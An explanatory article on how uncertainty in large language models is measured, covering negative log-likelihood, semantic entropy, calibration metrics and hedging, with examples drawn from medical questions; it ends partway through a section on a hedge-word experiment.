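# Statistical and in-dialogue uncertainty in large language models, and why clinical vocabulary strains both

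## What uncertainty means for a language model, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them medical questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 31% of US adults in 2024 reported using one for first explanations or advice about symptoms. Some of the answers are wrong, but these usually read as fluently as the right ones. Uncertainty measures are meant to help a user, or another piece of software, identify which answers need checking.

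A language model's uncertainty can appear in its output probabilities or in the text of its reply. The probabilities can spread over many possible continuations, so that several answers to the same question disagree, and a number computed from that spread is a measure of statistical uncertainty. In-dialogue uncertainty is doubt expressed in the reply itself, as a "perhaps", a percentage, a refusal to answer or a question back to the user. The term comes from *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which measured it by counting hedge words.

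### From one token to a whole answer

At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of entries or more. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. After the text "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin", for example, the token "C" might get a probability of 0.97 and "D" 0.01, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.02. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random drawing is why the same question can yield different answers.

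The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and all earlier tokens in view. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood. It is zero for an answer with probability 1 and grows as the answer becomes less probable:

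$$\text{NLL}(s) = -\log p(s \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

This score is flawed because it makes longer answers look more uncertain even when every token has the same probability. If a model gives each token it produces a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. With natural logarithms, the negative log-likelihoods are 0.53 and 2.11, so the longer answer looks four times as uncertain.

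The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\text{NLL}_{\text{norm}}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Both answers now score 0.105. Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to this number, or 1.11 here. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of rolling a fair six-sided die at every step.

Length normalisation is a rule of thumb. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that the normalised values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they no longer form a probability distribution. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) interprets dividing by length as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is true for some tasks but not others.

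Length normalisation does not fully remove the length bias on real tasks either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on translation, news summaries and school mathematics, with 2,000 items from each dataset. The raw uncertainty score rose with length, as expected. But perplexity fell as answers got longer, and so did mean token entropy, which averages the spread of the whole distribution at each step, so normalisation had reversed the bias. In translation, the length of the output had almost no relation to its quality, so the trend was an artefact. Vashurin and colleagues removed it by fitting a straight line of uncertainty against length and keeping only the distance from the line. Mathematics needed more care, because longer solutions were wrong more often and part of the trend therefore carried information.

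Another weakness of an average is that it gives every token the same weight. Suppose a model answers "The diagnosis is sarcoidosis", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first three words and 0.3 for the name of the disease. If each word is one token, the normalised score is 0.31. If the model instead writes "The diagnosis that best fits this patient is sarcoidosis", again with 0.99 for each word before the disease and 0.3 for the disease, the score drops to 0.14. The five extra words lower the score even though the model is just as uncertain about the disease.

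Unimportant words can also raise an uncertainty score. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a physics question with "density of an object", where "of" contributes a very large share of the uncertainty although "density" carries the meaning. Duan and colleagues estimated each token's relevance by deleting it and using a second model to measure how much the meaning changed. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, most of the tokens generated by the model OPT-13b had little relevance, but together they accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. Duan and colleagues therefore weight each token's term by its relevance instead of by 1/*L*.

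### Several answers to one question

A single answer reveals little about the alternatives. Predictive entropy takes them in by averaging the negative log-likelihood over *N* sampled answers, that is, answers drawn at random from the same model to the same question. With $s^{(j)}$ for the *j*-th of them:

$$\text{PE}(x) \approx \frac{\text{NLL}(s^{(1)}) + \dots + \text{NLL}(s^{(N)})}{N}$$

Entropy is high when the model is likely to produce different text each time. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. It can be estimated by sampling answers and averaging their negative log probabilities, which are 0.69 for "Paris", 0.92 for "Rome" and 2.30 for "London". A sample of five "Paris", four "Rome" and one "London" also gives 0.94. The single "London" contributes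 almost a quarter of the total, so estimates from small samples vary considerably depending on whether they include an improbable answer.

If we replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and keep the same probabilities, the model gives the right capital nine times in ten, but the entropy is still 0.94 because predictive entropy counts each wording as a separate answer. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning before calculating the entropy, which lowers the result to 0.33.

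All these formulas require token probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) classify methods by the access they require. White-box methods use the token probabilities or the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the text, for instance by sampling several answers and counting how many distinct meanings they contain, which requires running the model several times.

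### Doubt in the reply

In-dialogue uncertainty takes four forms. Hedging weakens a statement with words such as "possibly" or "may". A stated confidence is a number or phrase the model gives, when asked, to rate its own answer. Abstention is declining to answer because of uncertainty, though *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any refusal to answer, including refusals for safety reasons. Asking means putting a question to the user before committing to an answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations, tests two of these separately, with one theme for hedging where the evidence is weak or the situation ambiguous and another for asking about missing clinical details (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

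Liu and colleagues use the example question "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" To measure statistical uncertainty, a researcher might draw ten answers from the model and find that six say yes, three say no and one recommends paracetamol instead. The user sees only one of the ten. In-dialogue uncertainty is the doubt expressed in that one reply, such as "Ibuprofen is probably fine" (a hedge), "Yes, 80% sure" (a stated confidence), "I can't advise on this" (abstention), or "Do you have kidney disease or a history of stomach ulcers?" (asking). The reply might also express no doubt, so the user could see a flat "Yes" even when three of the other nine answers say no. Ten identical answers can also all include the word "may", because it is common in medical writing.

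Recent results suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty often diverge in practice. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their answers from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the probability of the chosen option. Averaged over whole tasks, the two correlated moderately (*r* = 0.48). On individual questions, which matter most when someone is deciding whether to trust an answer, the mean correlation was 0.135. Many ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, so they did not distinguish one question from another.

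Hedging is little better as a guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which left about three-quarters of the wrong answers unhedged. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisive a reply sounds with how often sampled answers contradict it. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

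### Missing knowledge and missing information

Ten conflicting answers about ibuprofen could mean that the model's training text contained too little about the drug. They could also mean that the right answer depends on details about the patient that are missing from the question. Uncertainty that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge is epistemic, and more or better training data can reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from the question or the patient is aleatoric. Liu and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers given the question as asked, $H(p(y \mid x))$. Even a perfectly trained model could not reduce it without more information.

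A system that lacks knowledge can look the matter up or abstain, but it should ask for clarification when the question is vague. Liu and colleagues had a language model make clear medical exam questions vague, for example by removing clinical details, and accuracy dropped. They then trained a small classifier on the internal activations of four open models to detect vague questions before the models answered. Asking for clarification of those questions raised accuracy by 9.48% on average.

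The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. In *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show that accepted definitions contradict each other even in toy cases. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two hypotheses about an event: that it always happens and that it never does. Some researchers call this maximal epistemic uncertainty because the remaining hypotheses disagree completely, while others call it nearly minimal because only two remain. The distinction is even less clear in conversation. The uncertainty about ibuprofen is irreducible if the chatbot has only the original question to go on, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking about kidney disease. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to machine-learning researchers using two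 terms for many distinct quantities.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) follows a common convention and classes the entropy of a single model's answers as aleatoric. This label can mislead readers. A model's answers also vary when it lacks knowledge, so high entropy alone does not show that the question caused the variation.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) classify the causes of uncertainty more practically, by what a system should do about each. They add a third cause, a question with several correct answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Sampled answers will disagree, though each may be right. The system doesn't need to fix anything, but a score based on disagreement will still flag the question.

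### How to tell whether a measure works

An uncertainty score is useful if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, unprompted hedging had an AUROC of 0.56. Most answers there had no hedge, whether right or wrong, so most pairs were ties.

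AUROC concerns order only. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, and a patient who reads "90% sure" needs the number itself to mean something. That property is calibration: of all the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the shortfall. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, one sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

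$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions in five bins, of which two are empty:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
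| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.104, but this figure depends heavily on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give 0.18 if a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the lower of the two bins it borders, and 0.24 if it goes into the upper. Large test sets reduce this problem, but comparing ECE values from studies that use different bins is still risky.

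A model can score perfectly on either calibration or ranking while scoring badly on the other. A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Conversely, a model that gets six out of ten questions right, and states 99% for the right answers and 98% for the wrong ones, ranks them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.39. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this split. Models with extra training to follow instructions had an ECE of 0.287 for their stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for their base models, but their ratings tracked the internal probabilities at least as closely.

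Someone running a medical service may care more about how much accuracy improves if the system doesn't answer when it is least sure. An accuracy-rejection curve shows this by plotting accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. For example, suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 12 of its 20 most uncertain answers are wrong. Rejecting those 20 leaves 80 answers, of which 72 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But 20 people get no answer, including 8 who would have had a correct one.

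Random rejection would have left accuracy at 80%, and a perfect score would have removed all 20 errors, so the improvement is half of what was possible at that point. Taking the same ratio over the area under the curve gives the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Goloburda and colleagues used it to compare 16 uncertainty measures on five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1). Stated confidence scored well on clear questions with one correct answer, averaging 0.611, but fell to 0.262 on questions with several correct answers. When the researchers mixed both types with ambiguous questions, the best of the 16 measures scored 0.426. A good result on clear, single-answer questions is therefore weak evidence about the questions patients type.

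Wording is a further difficulty. The vocabulary of medicine has several features that quiz questions rarely bring out:

- synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction"
- abbreviations, such as "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis
- near-identical names with opposite meanings, such as "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) and "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar)
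- rare terms, such as "phaeochromocytoma", a tumour that usually arises in the adrenal gland
- conventional hedges, such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" in a report on a chest X-ray

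## Semantic entropy: scoring the meaning of whole answers

Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by measuring how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning, whatever words they use. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and tested it on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) revised the method and applied it to newer models and longer answers.

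### Confabulation

People now use "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. Farquhar and colleagues look for a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. A confabulation is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the random sampling of tokens. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that blocks G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. A model confabulates if it answers G12C on some runs and G12D, another mutant form, on others.

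Asking again exposes an arbitrary error, but not one that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training text, a systematic fault in reasoning or a falsehood that training has rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these repeated errors from their definition because they have different causes and need different remedies. The method's value therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

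### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token. The researchers sampled one more answer at 0.1 and treated it as the model's reply. They computed the entropy from the first ten answers and tested whether it predicted an error in the eleventh.

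If the temperature is too low, the answers are all alike, and if it is too high, the model makes mistakes it would not otherwise make. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, but Farquhar and colleagues did not find the method very sensitive to such details.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. The check has to run in both directions. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" both entail the vaguer "Sotorasib targets KRAS", so a one-way check could put all three in one group. The vague answer entails neither of the specific ones, so a two-way check keeps them apart.

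The software attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because a short answer such as "KRAS G12C" is not a statement on its own and so cannot entail anything. As an answer to the question about sotorasib, it means the same as the full sentence.

It then goes through the answers in order, comparing each with one member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. One member is enough because sameness of meaning is transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C). Comparing every pair among ten answers would take 45 comparisons. If six of them name G12C and four name G12D, and the first names G12C, the software needs only 12.

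Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task on human-labelled sentence pairs, to decide entailment. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% of the time on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, whose decisions agreed well with those of human raters. Clinical answers are much harder to group. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* reported that grouping succeeded on only 30% of the questions.

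The last step is to add up the probabilities of the wordings $s$ that share a meaning $c$ and compute the entropy over meanings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

These sums run over every possible answer, but only the sampled answers are available. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add up the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, then divide by the total over all groups. The division is necessary because length normalisation inflates the probabilities. Suppose six answers name G12C with a normalised probability of 0.8 each, and four name G12D with 0.5 each. The sums, 4.8 and 2.0, are too large to be probabilities. Dividing both by 6.8 gives 0.71 and 0.29, and an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

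Discrete semantic entropy is a black-box version that simply counts answers. If $n_c$ of the $N$ sampled answers fall into group $c$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\,\log \frac{n_c}{N}$$

For the sotorasib question, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If each wording counts separately and all ten answers are worded differently, every share is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.30 nats. It would still be 2.30 if all ten named G12C in different words, whereas discrete semantic entropy would fall to zero.

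The score does not show which group is right. If six answers named G12D and four named G12C, it would still be 0.67. A high value marks the question as risky and counts equally against correct and incorrect replies.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, explains how the formula has changed since 2023. The earlier version averaged the negative log-probabilities of the groups with equal weight, while the later one weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight average is 1.20 nats, while the true entropy is 0.33. OATML found that the new formula gave much better results.

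### Tests on single-sentence answers

The method relies on a model's answers varying more in meaning when it is wrong, and Kuhn and colleagues found that they do. They had the 30-billion-parameter OPT model answer each question ten times. On TriviaQA, its ten answers fell into an average of 3.89 groups for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. Counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. The difference was smaller on CoQA, where the model could read a passage containing the answer, with 1.77 groups for questions it got wrong and 1.27 for those it got right. Counting groups gave an AUROC of 0.66 on CoQA, and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

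Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. The smallest had 7 billion parameters and the largest 70 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets:

- TriviaQA
- SQuAD, general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia
- NQ-Open, real queries to Google
- SVAMP, elementary-school word problems in mathematics
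- BioASQ, questions from the life sciences

The models answered in one sentence. They were not given the source passages, because they made too few mistakes when they could read them. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was right by comparing it with a reference answer.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, a length-normalised form of predictive entropy. The advantage did not depend on one kind of model, since semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one.

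One of the life-science questions was "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The protein transports lipids. LLaMA 2 70B answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth. When sampled again, the model answered that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, then the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, then the breakdown of fats. Each answer was fluent and specific, but no two agreed, so the entropy was high.

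The *Nature* figure of 0.790 combines BioASQ with trivia and arithmetic. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.87 for semantic entropy on BioASQ alone, using four newer models. Biomedical subject matter is therefore not an obstacle in itself, at least when the questions are short and have a definite answer.

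The main competing method in the *Nature* study was P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. The model samples several answers, then receives a prompt containing all of them, its most probable answer and the question of whether that answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence. Farquhar and colleagues also included up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. P(True) falls between statistical and in-dialogue uncertainty because the model assesses itself, as it does when it states a confidence, but the score is a token probability that the user never sees.

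P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, and a classifier trained on labelled examples had 0.687. The classifier loses accuracy when the questions differ from its training data. P(True) did better on larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might catch up on very capable ones.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because their tests counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method cannot detect. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because their trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error too. But the classifier was simple and had only 400 training examples per question set, so its result is weak evidence about the mix of errors.

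Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the mix of self-consistent and varying errors. They drew 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main reply. They then built two test sets for each model with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only varying ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral on questions from TriviaQA and the science set SciQ.

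| Measure | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy performs poorly on repeated errors almost by definition. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The results for the other two measures are more informative because those measures do not depend on disagreement between samples. They also lose accuracy, so a repeated error looks more like a right answer inside the model as well. The classifier still does much better than chance, but it needs labelled examples from the same question set.

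Larger models do not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answer, trained another classifier on the second model's activations, and combined the two classifiers' scores. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

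### Scoring paragraphs claim by claim

Two sentences that each state one fact either mean the same thing or do not. But two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others, so sorting whole paragraphs into groups by meaning makes little sense.

Sampling each sentence again does not solve the problem. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one version of a sentence in a biography describes the person's family and the next describes their profession. The versions differ because the model could have put these facts in either order, even if it is certain of both. In their benchmark of uncertainty methods, Vashurin and colleagues point out that another sampled text may leave out the claim altogether, so there is nothing to compare it with.

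The remedy in the *Nature* paper is to turn the paragraph back into short questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software computes discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim.
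5. The average over the six questions is the uncertainty score of the claim.

Suppose a paragraph contains the claim "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12C". One question might be "Which KRAS mutation does sotorasib target?" If the new answers are G12C, G12D and G12D, the claim and one answer agree on G12C while the other two answers agree on G12D, so the entropy is 0.69. Another question might be "What kind of drug is sotorasib?" If all three answers are "a KRAS inhibitor", they fit the claim and the entropy is zero. The average is 0.35, even though the model is evenly split between the two mutations. Farquhar and colleagues found that poorly aimed questions were the procedure's main source of error, and they asked for six questions per claim because three sometimes missed obvious aspects of it.

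"A KRAS inhibitor" is less specific than the claim, so the strict two-way check would have counted the two as different. For paragraphs, the researchers used a looser rule that matches two statements if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They chose it because DeBERTa, which made the entailment decisions in this experiment, missed some genuine matches.

They tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers found 45 to be wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and also did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. As the most uncertain claims were removed, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy on the rest until 20% were gone, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. The comparison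 is small, with only 45 errors, all made by one model in one kind of text. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since 150 claims require 900 questions and 2,700 answers, or about 130 answers for each biography.

GPT-4's hedging and refusals complicated the measurement. Unless told to be brief, the model gave long answers full of hedges, which is one reason the researchers asked it to use few words. It also often declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum, so the score partly measures abstention.

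### Grouping that is too fine or too coarse

Semantic entropy can flag a correct answer because the sampled answers differ in a detail that may not matter to the person asking. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The two-way check put these answers in different groups because the year does not entail the full date, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer that naive entropy would not have flagged. Farquhar and colleagues note that the distinction could matter in another context, so no single level of detail suits every question.

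The opposite mistake is to merge answers that differ. OATML reports that the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent when the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames. That would be harmless for many questions, but here the correct answer is the brain, and the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. Merging the two hides a real disagreement and makes the model look more certain than it is. OATML advises anyone who wants to use the method in practice to check examples from their own field.

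Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that these methods are limited by how they compare answers, not by the entropy formula. They tested the usual comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris."

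Sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers and place similar texts close together, had the opposite fault. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the two versions still had an average similarity of 0.91, so a tool that relies on embeddings could easily put G12C and G12D in the same group. The same problem could affect methods such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of by entailment.

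Hoche and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark each one as right or wrong. For training, they treated two right answers to the same question as having the same meaning, and a right and a wrong answer as having different meanings. They then replaced the entailment model with this one and tested it on six other models, three of which answered questions about images. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the time to compare the answers to one question fell from about 1.2 seconds to 0.03.

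Part of that gain may come from a low baseline. On TriviaQA, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.577 in these tests, whereas Li and Du measured between 0.82 and 0.86 on the same question set with other models. The new comparison model raised the score to 0.840, which is within the range Li and Du obtained without it.

Other researchers have stopped using all-or-nothing groups. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, object that semantic entropy ignores how similar the groups are to one another. Six answers of G12C and four of G12D give an entropy of 0.67, the same as six of G12C and four that name an entirely different protein. Their alternative uses the similarity between each pair of answers. Whether this helps depends on the question, since two answers can be close in wording and still lead to different treatments. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive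 Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but lets each answer belong partly to several, so that borderline cases do not make the model look too certain.

Li and Du also use partial membership. They score the similarity of each pair of answers by combining embeddings with two-way entailment, and derive each answer's degree of membership in several overlapping groups from these scores. Their uncertainty measure is zero if all answers share one meaning and grows as the weight spreads over more of them. One advantage is that the order of the answers no longer matters. In the original algorithm it can, because real entailment decisions are not perfectly transitive. The table gives their AUROCs on BioASQ with ten answers per question:

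| Model | Semantic entropy | Discrete version | Soft groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.844 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.817 | 0.816 | 0.842 |

Soft groups did better on every model, by 0.007 to 0.035. The soft method differs from semantic entropy in other ways too, so Li and Du also ran it with hard groups on the smallest model. The average AUROC over four question sets fell from 0.809 to 0.794. Softer grouping therefore helps modestly. The discrete version again performed almost as well, which matters for anyone who can see only the text of the answers.

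### Reducing the cost

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, and suggests that about five samples are plenty. But Li and Du found that the average AUROC of their soft method on Llama 3.2 1B kept rising after five samples, from 0.729 with three to 0.775 with five and 0.809 with ten. Going up to 50 samples added almost nothing.

Small samples also distort the entropy because they miss rare meanings. A meaning that the model produces 5% of the time is absent from about 60% of ten-answer samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that, for this reason, discrete semantic entropy is too low at the usual sample sizes, and corrects it by estimating the total number of meanings, including those the sample missed.

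*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) saves even more computation by avoiding repeated sampling. It trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations while the model produces a single answer. On Llama 2 7B, this classifier detected errors better than one trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong, but not as well as methods that needed ten times as much computation.

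*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) applies grouping to single tokens. The method sorts the model's vocabulary in advance into groups of tokens with similar meanings. At each step of the answer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are in the chosen token's group or begin the same word. If the model gives "television" a probability of 0.5 and "TV" 0.4, the step counts as 0.9 instead of 0.5. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of these sums over the whole answer.

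On six models with up to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.90 on TriviaQA and between 0.72 and 0.83 on two sets of web questions. The ungrouped probability of the answer did almost as well on TriviaQA (0.86 to 0.89). Grouping helped more on the web questions, where it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. Cao and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of the best sampling methods. The method's extra running time was 98% lower on average than that of Claim Conditioned Probability, which also needs only one answer but uses an entailment model.

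The saving comes with three limitations. This is a white-box method, so it needs the model's token probabilities and embeddings. Each token also has one fixed group, whatever the context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with the wrong words. And grouping tokens helps only where one word could replace another at the same point in the sentence. If the model could equally well begin with "The target of sotorasib is" or "Sotorasib targets", the split between the two openings still counts as uncertainty, although both lead to the same answer.

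## Hedge words compared with entropy

Measuring semantic entropy requires several sampled answers and a tool to compare them, while counting hedge words requires only one reply and a word list. Tomani and colleagues, at Meta and the Technical University of Munich, compared the two methods in April 2024. They found that entropy was a better signal of wrong answers and hedge words were a better signal of unanswerable questions.

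### The experiment

Tomani and colleagues counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in each reply, using a list other researchers had compiled to detect hedging in informal text. They wanted to know whether unprompted hedging carries any information, so they did not ask the models to express doubt. They measured statistical uncertainty with the negative log-likelihood of one answer, predictive entropy, and the equal-weight 2023 version of semantic entropy.

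The models came from Meta's Llama 2 family and had 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Meta released each size in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

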